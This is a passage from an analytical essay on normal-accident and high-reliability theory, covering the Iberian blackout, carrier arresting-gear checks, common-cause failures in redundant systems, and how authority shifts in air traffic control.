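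Perrow would probably call this a component failure accident, because FirstEnergy had not trimmed its trees properly and its staff broke operating rules. But the failed alarms, the idle program and the relay that acted on misleading readings hid the danger and then spread it, so the accident also involved interactions that should not occur in what he calls linear systems.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

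On 28 April 2025 the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds, and more than 50 million people lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published its *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* in March 2026. The report found no single cause and calls the blackout the first of its kind because excessive voltage drove it.

The trouble began half an hour earlier with two episodes of oscillation, in which power swung back and forth across the grid. Following an agreed procedure, operators in Spain and France reduced Spain's exports and reconnected lines (ten, according to Bialek), and the oscillations died away. But the lines were now carrying less power, so they absorbed less reactive power and the voltage rose. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors when the voltage dipped during the oscillations. Reconnecting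 them required a manual decision and took time, and at 12:32 only about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was in use.

Most Spanish wind and solar plants made things worse. Under the rules then in force, they absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. When a plant produced less, it absorbed less, and the voltage rose further. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* sets out what followed:

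| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants cut output by about 500 megawatts. Small wind and solar units lose another 208, and local networks draw 317 more |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 megawatts |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, removing 928 megawatts |
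| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

The transformer near Granada shows how poorly operators could see the danger. It disconnected because of excessive voltage, but the transmission line beside it was at 417.9 kilovolts, below both Spain's limit of 435 and the limit of 420 usual elsewhere in Europe. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, point out that protective relays often measure the voltage inside a plant or its local network, while control rooms monitor the transmission side. The operators at Three Mile Island had a similar problem with the relief valve's indicator.

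The last line of defence then failed. As the frequency fell, automatic equipment disconnected customers, as designed. Bialek explains that those customers had also been absorbing reactive power, so disconnecting them raised the voltage further and more generators shut down. Perrow objects to adding safety devices because a safeguard against one problem, here low frequency, can worsen another, here high voltage.

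Albustami and Taha simulated cascades on three test grids. With overvoltage relays, 11, 4 and 17 plants disconnected. Without them, voltage would have reached the relays' trigger level at only 3, 1 and 1 plants. The relays are needed to protect expensive equipment, but each one that disconnects a plant puts more strain on the plants nearby.

The blackout was also arguably foreseeable. Albustami and Taha think the exact path would have been hard to predict but the weaknesses were visible beforehand. Generators could disconnect at voltages barely above the permitted limit, some conventional plants regularly gave less voltage support than the rules required, and some relays were set too low. Portugal already required renewable plants to help control the voltage, and it had no voltage problem of its own until Spain's grid failed. According to Power Magazine, the investigators found very similar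 root causes in a 2024 grid failure in south-eastern Europe. The evening before the blackout, a power station in Andalusia that was due to run on 28 April became unavailable. ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025) records that the Spanish operator checked the grid's security and decided it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day.

The Iberian blackout is still closer to a normal accident than the 2003 blackout. Operators followed the procedure for oscillations and the emergency system worked as designed, yet both helped to raise the voltage. Failures in regulation and in maintaining standards keep it from being a pure case, as mistakes did for the Überlingen collision.

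Official incident records would have given little warning of the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025. According to the relevant chapter of the final report, reproduced on a Spanish blog as *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), none of the oscillations met the criteria for a reportable incident. The excessive voltage during the collapse did not count as a voltage violation either, because it lasted 16 seconds and the threshold is 30. Had the grid recovered, an analyst counting voltage violations would have found none in Spain that day.

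### Are power grids linear?

Perrow's chart puts power grids among tightly coupled but linear systems, near dams. That classification is fair for a grid on an ordinary day, because engineers know the physics well and can calculate in advance how power will move if a particular line fails.

It describes the two blackouts poorly. In both, operators relied on indirect information, protective devices acted on one another, and measures that helped with one problem worsened another. Perrow himself listed these as traits of complex systems. Grids have probably also become more complex since he drew the chart in 1984. Solar and wind plants connect through power electronics run by software, and Bialek says engineers do not fully understand some of the oscillations these can cause. Balkan Green Energy News reported in April 2026 that ENTSO-E's investigators had blamed excessive voltage for a blackout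 in North Macedonia, as they had for the one in Spain.

Power grids are not a counterexample to Perrow's theory, whether they are classed as linear or complex on his chart. If they are linear, a good record would not contradict any of his predictions. If they are complex as well as tightly coupled, he predicts occasional large failures that nobody foresaw, and grids have them.

Schulman and Roe have since accepted part of this. According to Roberts's summary of their later work, an organization cannot avoid power outages and should recover from them quickly, whereas it must never allow a release of radiation. Quick recovery is a sensible standard for a grid, but it is much weaker than requiring the grid never to fail.

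### How large blackouts get

Carreras, Newman, Dobson and Poole (2004), in *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts*, counted 427 blackouts in North American industry records from 1984 to 1998, about one every 13 days. Most were small, but the number of blackouts fell slowly as their size increased, roughly following a power law. This pattern, called a heavy tail, means that very large blackouts were far more common than they would be if sizes clustered around an average.

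If blackouts ten times as large were ten times as rare, then for every 1,000 blackouts that cut off 10,000 people, there would be 100 that cut off 100,000, ten that cut off a million and one that cut off ten million. Each group would total ten million people, so the single largest blackout would do as much harm as the thousand smallest combined. Researchers who visited for three years would probably miss it.

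The exact shape of the curve is uncertain. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2009), in *Power-Law Distributions in Empirical Data*, found that a power law was a plausible fit for American blackouts but could not rule out other curves, some with thinner tails. Still, the largest blackouts recur. Cascading failures blacked out much of the north-east in 1965, much of the West in August 1996, and the north-east again in 2003. Any one customer rarely experiences a blackout this large, but three in about sixty years is not rare for a system that is supposed never to fail.

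*Complex Systems Analysis of Series of Blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras, Lynch and Newman, 2007) proposes that the grid's spare capacity shrinks and recovers in a cycle. Demand grows and companies want to use their lines fully, so spare capacity shrinks until blackouts become more frequent. Engineers then strengthen the parts that failed, blackouts become rarer, and the pressure to load the lines more heavily returns. In the paper's computer model, this cycle keeps the grid close to the point where small failures can spread widely. Some ways of preventing small blackouts could make large ones more likely in the long run.

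By the same reasoning, a control room that handles every small disturbance well may make it easier for managers to run the grid with a smaller safety margin. The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The model simplifies both the grid and the people who run it, and storms, which also vary greatly in size, may account for part of the heavy tail. *Large Blackouts in North America* (Hines, Apt and Talukdar, 2009) found that large blackouts had not become less frequent between 1984 and 2006, despite better technology. This is what one would expect if the argument were right, but ageing equipment or poor investment could have had the same effect.

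### Pacific Gas and Electric after the Berkeley study

The utility later had failures in its electrical operations, the part of the company that the Berkeley group had picked out. In December 1998 a crew at a San Mateo substation left safety grounding connected when the equipment went back into service, and much of San Francisco lost power. The slip was a component failure of the kind that overlapping checks should catch.

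The gas pipeline explosion at San Bruno on 9 September 2010 killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes. The NTSB traced it to a badly welded section of pipe that the company had installed in 1956 and to the company's poor program for finding such defects. Electrical work at a gas terminal had upset the pressure controls that afternoon, and the rising pressure burst the pipe. The company also ran the control room that researchers admired, but its gas control room struggled to work out what had happened, and it took 95 minutes to stop the flow of gas.

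San Bruno provides little evidence of how well the utility's dispatchers balanced the grid. The Camp Fire is more relevant because a high-voltage transmission line started it. On 8 November 2018, a worn, roughly century-old metal hook broke on a tower in northern California. The live line swung loose, and sparks set fire to dry vegetation. The fire destroyed most of the town of Paradise and killed 85 people. In 2020 the utility pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter.

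Dispatchers could not have repaired the hook that morning, even by keeping frequency and voltage within limits. Its condition depended on inspections, budgets and decisions made over decades elsewhere in the company. The Berkeley group had studied only part of the company, so readers are wrong to apply the group's label to all of it.

The fires also changed what reliable operation means for Pacific Gas and Electric. The utility now cuts off power deliberately when dry winds could bring down its lines, and in late October 2019 it did so to more than 900,000 customers. Rochlin assumed, in defining high-reliability organizations, that they could not easily trade service for safety, but the utility made that trade in its shutoffs, which were far larger than the rolling blackouts of 2001.

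## When redundancy prevents accidents and when it does not

The three operations fail more often than their reputation suggests, but some of their routines have very good records, especially setting the arresting gear. Rochlin and colleagues attributed that record to redundancy and to crew members who know one another's jobs. Perrow thought redundancy could make a complex, tightly coupled system more dangerous. Both views can be right, because a backup that prevents one kind of failure may not prevent another.

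### Kinds of redundancy on a carrier

The Berkeley researchers described several ways in which a carrier provides for the failure of a part, a person or a whole unit:

| Kind of redundancy | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate equipment | A second device takes over if one fails | Computers, radar antennas |
| Spare supplies | The ship carries more than it needs at any one time | Extra aircraft and parts |
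| Cross-checks on decisions | Several people check the same decision | Arresting-gear settings, weapons loading |
| Units run below capacity | The remaining units take over a failed unit's work | The bridge |
| People trained for other jobs | Someone leaves their usual work to fill a gap | Officers and senior sailors who know several jobs |

Running units below capacity follows the same logic as the N-1 rule on a power grid. If three units share the work and any two must be able to do all of it, none can normally run above two-thirds of its capacity. This takes extra people, and a ship has few spare berths, so the Navy relies more on people who can step into other jobs. But whoever steps in has to leave another job, so this works only if the two jobs are not urgent at the same time.

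Fairly junior officers make crucial decisions in the Combat Direction Center, a single vulnerable place from which the ship's fighting is directed. The researchers noticed several people there who were "just watching", and found that every task had a backup somewhere. For example, a radar aircraft or another ship could take over control of the fighters. The reliability of such a backup depends on its crew. In December 2024, the crew of the cruiser Gettysburg, one of the Truman's escorts, mistook the carrier's fighters for missiles.

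### How the arresting-gear checks work

The tower and the landing signal officers identify the approaching aircraft and tell an arresting-gear officer, who passes the setting to the four engine teams in their separate compartments below deck. People in the tower and on the landing signal officers' platform repeat the settings for everyone listening. According to Rochlin and colleagues, experienced listeners react almost instantly to anything outside the routine, even though they do not follow every word.

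An aircraft catches only one of the four wires, and only that wire's engine can stop it, so the other three engines don't protect against a wrong setting on that one. If each team makes a mistake once in 1,000 settings, the chance that the aircraft catches a wrongly set wire is still one in 1,000. Separate teams do keep one team's mistake from affecting the other three engines, and someone listening to the settings may notice that one differs from the rest.

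A mistake in the tower is more dangerous because it can reach all four engines. Each team follows the tower's instruction and sets the same wrong weight, so the four settings agree. Rochlin and colleagues wrote that the four settings could fail together only at the tower, where the Navy had added other independent checks. For instance, a landing signal officer who can see the aircraft may notice that the tower has named the wrong type.

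On 29 January 2005, none of the checks on the USS Kitty Hawk prevented a jet from landing with the arresting wire set wrongly. Stars and Stripes' *Investigators piece together what caused Kitty Hawk jet accident* reported that the crew had set the wire for a different aircraft. The Super Hornet fighter made what looked like a perfect landing, but the wire tore and whipped across the deck, injuring six sailors, and the aircraft fell into the sea. Rear Admiral James Kelly, the strike group's commander, said the equipment had worked exactly as it should and blamed a series of small errors and poor communication.

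One such accident is consistent with the experienced crew's estimate of six or seven serious setting errors in the fleet in twenty years, or about one in 1.5 million settings. But nobody knows how much the listeners reduce that rate, because corrected errors go unrecorded. Assuming every uncorrected error is serious, the checks miss only one error in 1,500 if the teams initially get one setting in 1,000 wrong, but one in 15 if the teams initially get only one in 100,000 wrong. In the second case, the low rate of serious errors is mostly due to the people who set the engines.

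The checks also cover only the weight setting, so they would not catch a badly repaired engine. In March 2016 sailors on the USS Dwight D. Eisenhower failed to fix a fault properly, which left the engine on the No. 4 wire unable to stop an E-2C radar aircraft. The aircraft narrowly missed crashing into the water, according to Navy Times' *Horrific cable mishap caused by maintenance errors* (2016). Investigators blamed three sailors and a needlessly complicated maintenance procedure. A GAO report from the 1970s, *Naval Aircraft Accidents During Launch And Recovery Operations*, listed defects in catapults and arresting gear among the causes of 29 accidents during carrier launches and recoveries over five and a half years.

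### Checks that share a cause

If two independent checks each miss an error with probability p, both miss it with probability p². When each misses one error in 100, together they miss one in 10,000.

*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) explains why this multiplication is important to aviation regulators. The FAA requires critical parts of an airliner to fail no more than once in a billion hours of use. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can demonstrate this by testing. But engineers can test two parts to a much lower standard and multiply their probabilities of failure. If each part has a one in 10,000 chance of failing over some period, the chance that both fail is one in 100 million, provided their failures are independent.

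They often are not. Suppose that a share b of each check's misses has a common cause that makes both checks miss. The chance that both miss is then about

bp + ((1 − b)p)².

If each check misses 1% of the time (p = 0.01) and a tenth of those misses share a cause (b = 0.1), the chance that both checks miss is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about one in 900. The first term is the chance of a miss from the common cause, and the second is the chance that both checks miss for separate reasons. Joint misses are about 11 times as common as they would be with independent checks.

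Adding checks barely helps once a common cause accounts for most of the missed errors. Three independent checks that each miss one error in 100 would together miss one in a million. If 10% of each check's misses come from a cause that affects all three, they would together miss about one in 1,000, and a dozen such checks would do no better. Reducing that share to 1% would bring the rate for just two checks down to about one in 5,000. It is therefore usually better to make two checks more different from each other than to add a third that resembles them.

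Common causes of failure are easy to overlook. On 24 June 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 over the Indian Ocean, and they restarted only after the aircraft had descended out of the cloud. The industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of a quadruple engine failure as an instrument fault. In 1996 the guidance computer on the first Ariane 5 rocket shut down when its software produced a number too large for it to handle. The identical backup shut down for the same reason, and the rocket broke up. People can also cause physically separate machines to fail together. Dulac and colleagues describe a Lockheed L-1011 airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had installed oil plugs without seals on each one.

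Engineers try to make backups fail differently by having separate teams design them or by using different sources of information. Downer cites Navy navigators, who check a satellite position against bearings on landmarks. Experiments suggest that varied designs are safer than identical copies, but less safe than multiplying their individual failure probabilities would predict. Separate teams often have similar training and work from the same description of the problem, so they may overlook the same unusual conditions.

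### How a backup can cause harm

Perrow and Sagan argue that redundancy can itself cause accidents. Sagan wrote *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) in response to proposals to post more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He warned that this could make the sites less secure. *Accidents, Normal* credits his earlier work with developing this part of the theory.

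Redundancy can cause accidents because a backup adds parts, and those parts can fail in harmful ways. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

Downer illustrates the trade-off with an imaginary aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one in ten chance of failing during a flight, and one in ten of those failures is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. With two engines, the chance of losing the aircraft is about 2.8 per cent. With four, it is about 3.9 per cent, because the extra engines increase the risk of an explosion by more than they reduce the risk of losing all power. Boeing used this kind of analysis, with far more reliable engines, when it chose two engines for its 777.

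Redundancy can also hide faults. The Boeing 737's rudder control had two slides, one that did most of the work and one in reserve. In 1995 the FAA warned that the reserve slide could fail without anyone noticing, leaving the aircraft one failure away from disaster for long periods. The closed valves on the backup lines at Three Mile Island were a similar hidden fault.

Shared responsibility may make people less careful. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed on its return to Earth, apparently because somebody had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in its reviews, and Norman suspects that each checked less carefully because so many others were checking too. This is possible, but 100 careful reviewers would also miss a mistake if they all relied on the same wrong drawing, and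 the example fits both explanations. Either explanation could also apply to the Truman's arresting gear. After reading the investigation into the loose pin, the strike group's commander said that "multiple individuals at all levels of leadership were complicit" in the poor maintenance, according to AP.

Finally, a backup can encourage people to take more risk. Sagan's example, reproduced in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, is the January 1986 launch of the space shuttle Challenger. Each booster joint had two rubber seals, called O-rings, and engineers feared that cold weather would stop the primary one from sealing in time. Four senior managers at the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, at first supported a delay but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the secondary O-ring. The cold had stiffened both seals, and both failed.

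Sagan thinks trust in the backup explains the decision to launch Challenger better than schedule pressure. He also disagrees with the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who blamed rules and habits that had gradually made dangerous flights seem acceptable. All three explanations can be partly true, since managers under pressure to launch have a reason to welcome news of a backup.

### How strong are the objections?

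These examples show that redundancy can backfire, but not that it usually does. Yellman (2006) argues in *Redundancy in Designs* that Sagan overemphasized its pitfalls. Bunn similarly argues in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that Sagan's arguments give officials reason to think carefully about the number of guards, but do not show that extra guards would bring no substantial benefit. Bunn notes that Sagan acknowledges this.

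Models also partly support Sagan. Ghaffarzadegan, in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common causes. *Redundancy and Reliability* gives a short mathematical proof that a larger team can be less reliable than a smaller one if its members leave the effort to others. Both papers show that redundancy can reduce reliability under their assumptions, but they don't measure how often this happens.

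Carelessness alone would have to be severe to cancel the benefit of a second check. If one person working alone misses one error in 100, two people checking independently would do worse only if each became more than ten times as careless, missing more than one error in ten. If a tenth of their misses shared a cause, becoming about six and a half times as careless would be enough. Sagan's argument is therefore strongest where people share blind spots as well as responsibility.

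### Why reliable parts can make an unsafe system

Leveson and colleagues agree with much of what Perrow says about redundancy, but think that both he and the Berkeley group overlook the distinction between reliability and safety. In engineering, reliability is the probability that a part does what its specification requires, for a given time and under given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can produce reliably while poisoning its neighbours, and it would be safe if it were never built, though it would then produce nothing.

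Dulac and colleagues' main example is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft that crashed on Mars. As its legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief signal, which was expected. The onboard software treated the signal as evidence of a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines too early. The legs, software and engines all worked as specified, so a second computer with the same specification would have shut down the engines too. Dulac and colleagues say that most accidents involving software come from mistaken requirements of this sort.

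Leveson and colleagues conclude that the two sides are arguing about different systems. Redundancy can protect a loosely coupled system against random failures of its parts, but it cannot correct a design error and may make a complex, tightly coupled system more dangerous. They regard redundancy and protective devices as among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe. Simpler or more loosely coupled designs are often more effective, as are small measures such as connectors that fit only one way round. A switch that could not be installed upside down would probably have protected Genesis better than many more reviewers.

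Leveson and colleagues acknowledge that simple, loosely coupled designs are often less efficient. They note that a carrier could reduce accidents by landing aircraft more slowly and only in perfect weather, but that this would hamper training for combat. The Berkeley group partly recognized the difference between reliability and safety in 1987, when Rochlin and colleagues described a trade-off between "operational and safety reliability" in the number of aircraft and spare parts a ship carries.

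A human check can also do more than a duplicate part such as a spare valve, which can only replace another valve. An experienced sailor listening for anything unusual may notice a problem that no designer anticipated. Leveson and colleagues are right that such a sailor cannot be relied on to catch a design error, but the sailor might still catch one.

Leveson (2024) applies the preference for simple designs to nuclear command systems. She writes that none of their few false alarms in the past 50 years led to a loss, mostly because of very conservative engineering. This looks too generous in light of Sagan's archival work. As Downer summarizes it, false signals from safety devices and backups in the American missile-warning system nearly started nuclear wars, and Sagan thought luck was much of the reason they did not.

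### Which safeguards survive these objections?

The arresting-gear checks are the best example here of redundancy preventing accidents. Each setting has one right answer, most slips probably affect only one arresting-gear engine, and listeners can catch a mistake before the aircraft lands. But the checks do not refute Perrow, because the procedure is simple and visible, and Leveson and colleagues expect redundancy to succeed in such cases. The checks are less effective against a misidentified aircraft and do not help with a hidden mechanical fault. The carrier's other backups depend on having enough trained people, and the U.S. Navy found too few on the Truman.

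In air traffic control, spacing protects aircraft more than backups do, because it leaves time to correct almost any mistake, including one that nobody predicted. The collision-avoidance system TCAS is a valuable independent check, but it needs a working transponder in the other aircraft. Unlike a listener on a carrier's flight deck who reports a wrong setting, it also gives pilots instructions, and at Überlingen these conflicted with the controller's.

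Separate control centers are a weaker safeguard than they appear because they share a network. A router fault in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 13 November 2026 affected every en route center.

The N-1 rule requires the grid to withstand the failure of any one line, and spare lines work well when that failure is random. They worked badly in Ohio in 2003, when poor tree trimming exposed three major lines to the same danger. In Spain in 2025, more power plants with the same protective settings would not have helped much, because high voltage was disconnecting such plants one after another.

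Two checks can also fail together without a common cause, as the utility's alarms and the regional coordinator's monitoring program did in the Ohio blackout. If each had been down 1 per cent of the time, independently of the other, both would have been down together for less than an hour a year. Either the operators were very unlucky that afternoon, or the checks were down far more than 1 per cent of the time.

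## How authority shifts with the pace of work

Someone who spots a problem can prevent an accident only by acting on it or by quickly reaching someone who can. Perrow doubted that a complex, tightly coupled system could give the right people the authority to act. The Berkeley group thought it had seen crews and controllers do this every day by changing who was in charge as the work sped up.

### Perrow's dilemma

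According to *Accidents, Normal*, trouble spreads quickly in a tightly coupled system and the work must follow a fixed order, so people need fast instructions that everyone obeys. Perrow thought only those at the top could see the state of the whole system, so they should give the instructions. In an interactively complex system, however, small failures combine in ways that no plan covers. The operators closest to the equipment have the best chance of working out what is happening, so they need freedom to depart from the plan. A system with both properties needs central and local control at once, which Perrow considered difficult and perhaps impossible.

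The operators at Three Mile Island faced this problem. Their training, a central instruction given in advance, had taught them not to let the pressurizer fill, which was the wrong priority for that combination of faults. But freedom to improvise might not have helped either, because they did not know the core was losing water.

Perrow found that risky systems usually erred towards central control, which designers and managers tend to prefer. He saw no clear solution except extensive redesign, which would make the systems less efficient. His example was Canada's reactors, which were reportedly more forgiving than American ones but far less efficient.

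His claim about what people at the top can see is the weakest step in his argument. Central control helps only when the controllers have an accurate picture of the system. In Ohio in 2003, FirstEnergy's control room had the authority to cut off customers and save the grid, but its alarms had failed, and people telephoning from outside understood the danger better.

### Three ways of working

La Porte and Consolini answered in 1991 that an organization need not choose one kind of authority for all occasions. They described three modes, which the same people move between:

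| Mode | What triggers it | Who decides | How people talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Ordinary workload | The person with the higher rank | Formal orders and reports, following written procedures |
| High tempo | A peak in the workload | The person with the most relevant skill | Brief, constant exchanges in which juniors may correct seniors |
| Emergency | A specific event, such as a fire | Whoever holds the role assigned in the plan | Short messages that everyone has rehearsed |

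Formally, a carrier is always in the routine mode. Rochlin and colleagues expected constant salutes and formal orders. They often found them, but not during flight operations. A senior officer told them to think of the different arrangements as "overlays" on the formal organization. Many officers changed roles numerous times in one busy day.

Even when planning the next day's flying, officers from many units bargained largely as equals, in person and by phone, over aircraft, weapons, training and maintenance. Each resisted demands that might endanger their own unit while pressing the others for support, and a superior stepped in only when they deadlocked, which was rare. Rank still mattered. Rochlin and colleagues thought the informal bargaining worked because everyone's place in the hierarchy was settled, and because officers competing for promotion would all suffer if the unit did badly.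 The researchers rarely saw anyone hoard information.

In La Porte and Consolini's example of the high-tempo mode in air traffic control, a controller's radar screen is filling with aircraft. The controller has less and less time to look ahead, so colleagues who are free come over and watch for possible conflicts between aircraft. They say little because the controller is also listening to pilots, but they can point to a danger or suggest a turn. The controller still gives all the instructions, so pilots hear one voice. When traffic thins, the colleagues drift away.

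The San Francisco Bay wind-shift plan instead relies on preparation, as the response to a fire does, although a change of wind is less severe. Aircraft take off and land into the wind, which usually blows from the west there. When a storm brings wind from the south-east, the region's main airports have to reverse their traffic. Their approach paths are so close together that they must coordinate the change, often with many aircraft already on the way in. Controllers have the new routes ready, so they don't have to redesign the airspace while directing traffic, but they must still decide when to switch and which aircraft will be the last to use the old routes.

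A rehearsed plan of this sort is central control exercised in advance, because people who can consider the whole system work out the response and operators then practise it. Leveson and colleagues call this the most common way to make quick local decisions safe. But it works only for events that somebody foresaw, and nobody foresees a normal accident. Of the three modes, only the high-tempo one, in which skilled people improvise, does much to answer Perrow.

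### The authority to stop

The best-known example of local authority on a carrier is the rule about halting flight operations. According to Rochlin and colleagues, even the lowest-ranked sailor on the deck may stop them immediately without permission, and must do so when circumstances require it. Superiors may review or even criticize the decision, but they don't punish a sailor for being wrong, and they often publicly congratulate one who was right.

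The promise not to punish matters because a sailor can be right to stop the deck even when the halt turns out to have been unnecessary. Suppose that losing an aircraft and its crew is 10,000 times as bad as a short halt, and that a halt would prevent the loss. Stopping is then worthwhile if the chance of a loss is above one in 10,000. A sailor who stops the deck whenever the chance is one in 1,000 is right to do so, but 999 of every 1,000 halts will turn out to have been unnecessary. If the Navy punished unnecessary halts, it would mostly punish people for good judgment, and sailors would learn to wait until they were certain.

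Leveson and colleagues point out that a junior sailor can stop a landing but cannot order one. Stopping a landing puts the operation in a safe state, and a carrier usually has little other traffic around it, so the sailor doesn't need to know what is happening elsewhere. The rule therefore provides little evidence that junior people can safely make decisions that depend on the state of the whole system.

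Researchers are right to support the rule that any sailor who sees a hazard can stop a landing, but they make stopping sound a little safer than it is. A pilot with enough fuel for two more attempts has only one left after the next wave-off. A sailor who sees a loose tool on the landing strip doesn't know how much fuel the pilot has, so the rule is safe as long as somebody else is watching the fuel.

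At a busy airport, stopping a landing can create a new danger within seconds. In 2013 the NTSB examined five incidents in which an aircraft that had abandoned its landing came too close to other traffic, according to *NTSB recommends changes after near misses on go-arounds* by AOPA, an American pilots' association. Three happened in Las Vegas. The magazine Flying reported that in each case the two aircraft had different tower controllers, who were using different radio frequencies.

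An NTSB report describes a similar conflict at New York's Kennedy airport. One controller had cleared a Cayman Airways Boeing 737 to land, and another had cleared a Chilean Boeing 767 to take off from a different runway. The 737 broke off its approach and climbed into conflict with the departing 767. Controllers then turned the two aircraft in different directions. Going round is usually a sensible decision, but a pilot in the last seconds of an approach cannot know everything that is happening on the other runways.

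Leveson and colleagues would let pilots keep the right to go round but change the system around them, for example with different landing and take-off procedures or new runways. On 4 July 2013, three days after the NTSB issued its recommendation, a Southwest Airlines flight was involved in another conflict at Las Vegas. The two aircraft came within about 0.21 nautical miles horizontally and 400 to 500 feet vertically, according to accidents.app's *Aviation Accident Summaries*. After this incident and another like it, the FAA eventually made a change of this kind, adding rules for runways that do not cross but whose flight paths may.

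### Do the three modes solve the dilemma?

Dulac and colleagues think the systems the Berkeley group studied never posed Perrow's dilemma. La Porte and Consolini reported that everyone in these organizations, whatever their rank, learns to "own" a problem until they solve it or somebody better placed takes it over. Dulac and colleagues reply that this works only where the parts are loosely coupled, because in a complex, tightly coupled system one person's sensible remedy may interfere with another's.

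The ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987 is good evidence that local decisions can interact badly. In an analysis by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, separate people made decisions about the ship's design, the harbor, the cargo, the passengers, the timetable and the running of the ship, and none of them knew how their choices would combine. The case is weaker evidence against giving front-line workers more authority when the pace picks up, because people in offices made many of those decisions well before the voyage, whereas controllers around a radar screen can see and correct one another.

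That closeness may be the best explanation of why the Berkeley arrangements work. Perrow assumed that the people who understand a local fault are not the ones who can see the whole system. Around one radar screen they are nearly the same people, and on a flight deck the tower can see much of what the crew sees. A group this small can combine local knowledge with a fairly complete view of the system by talking. The operators of a grid that covers several countries cannot work this closely together.

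The three modes also assign authority differently at different times, but Perrow's dilemma concerns conflicting demands at the same moment. Switching from rank to skill when the pace picks up does not help if a fault calls for quick central orders and local investigation at once. At Überlingen, both central and local control would have lacked information, because the telephones were down and the controller did not know what TCAS had advised.

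The modes therefore let organizations avoid the dilemma when their operations are small and visible enough. Dulac and colleagues go too far in denying these operations any interactive complexity, since a flight deck can jam or burn in ways nobody planned for. But most decisions that junior people make there are simple, and the Berkeley papers describe no case in which people working in the high-tempo mode resolved a hidden interaction of the kind that the operators at Three Mile Island failed to handle.

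### What later studies found

Later research on carriers supported the finding that authority moves. *Decision Dynamics in Two High Reliability Military Organizations* (Roberts, Stout and Halpern, 1994) found that decision-making on two nuclear-powered carriers appeared to change often, and that men at the lowest levels could make important decisions. Roberts had helped to found the Berkeley project, so this is not independent confirmation.

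The idea then became general advice. A summary of a 2001 book by Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, reproduced by Finland's transport agency Traficom, recommends letting decisions "migrate" to the people with the expertise to make them and loosening the hierarchy when work is busiest. In the 2007 edition of *Managing the Unexpected*, Weick and Sutcliffe give an example that shows the risk, the Cerro Grande fire in New Mexico, a planned burn that escaped. The crews suddenly had to fight a fire they had meant to manage, and the shifting command structure is listed among the weak points that failed when the wind rose. People on a carrier know in advance who will take over, but they may not know when command changes because staff come and go unexpectedly.

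People can also fail to use the authority they have. *Accidents, Normal* describes Scott Snook's study of two American fighters that shot down two friendly helicopters in the 1990s. The weather was clear, the helicopters were following an announced flight plan, and the fighters flew past once to look at them. Controllers aboard a radar aircraft were responsible for both pairs but did not intervene.

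The January 2025 collision near Washington is the best-documented case of a switch that came too late. According to slides from the NTSB's (2026) board meeting, the helicopter control position was separate for less than an hour and a half that day. It had been combined with the main position for more than five hours before the accident, and nobody was required to log the change.

Homendy told Congress that 10 to 15 minutes before the collision, the controller was handling five airplanes and five helicopters and felt "a little overwhelmed". He thought about asking for a second controller, but a helicopter left and he decided he could manage. He later said he would have asked if two more had arrived. Traffic then rose to seven airplanes and five helicopters, and in the last two minutes he and the pilots exchanged 29 transmissions, about one every four seconds.

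The people around him behaved differently from the controllers in La Porte and Consolini's example. His assistant was writing down what the helicopters were doing when the conflict alert sounded. The supervisor was listening over a loudspeaker and looking out of the window, and said afterwards there had been no need to split the job because they had only one helicopter at a time. The NTSB thought his long time on duty and complacency had probably dulled his attention. Its statement of probable cause includes the workload of the combined positions and the lack of any process for judging risk as conditions changed.

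Some of the tower's controllers preferred the combined job because one person could follow all the traffic without coordinating with a colleague. This is a small version of Perrow's dilemma. Two controllers at Las Vegas each had only part of the information, while one controller at Washington had all of it but too little time to review it. The NTSB concluded that the positions should have been separate, and that a helicopter controller might have given the crew an earlier and better warning.

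Authority had passed to the helicopter's pilots with visual separation, and it also failed to return to the controller at the end. Wilson (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, explains that visual separation reduced controllers' workload, which gave them a reason to approve it as early as possible, and that they could overestimate what a helicopter crew had seen. When the alert sounded, FAA rules required the controller to warn both crews and, if feasible, tell them which way to go. He asked the helicopter crew a question instead. Homendy notes that this took less mental effort than a full warning, which must include the other aircraft's position, its distance and an instruction.

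The person who most needed help therefore had the least attention to spare for asking. The tower's procedures gave controllers no guidance on when to ask for relief, and the NTSB recommended a risk-assessment tool and limits on time at work for supervisors. A fixed trigger would depend even less on judgment. If the tower had split the two jobs whenever one controller had ten aircraft, a second controller would have taken over the helicopters at least ten minutes before the collision.

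## Training and shared culture as explanations of reliability

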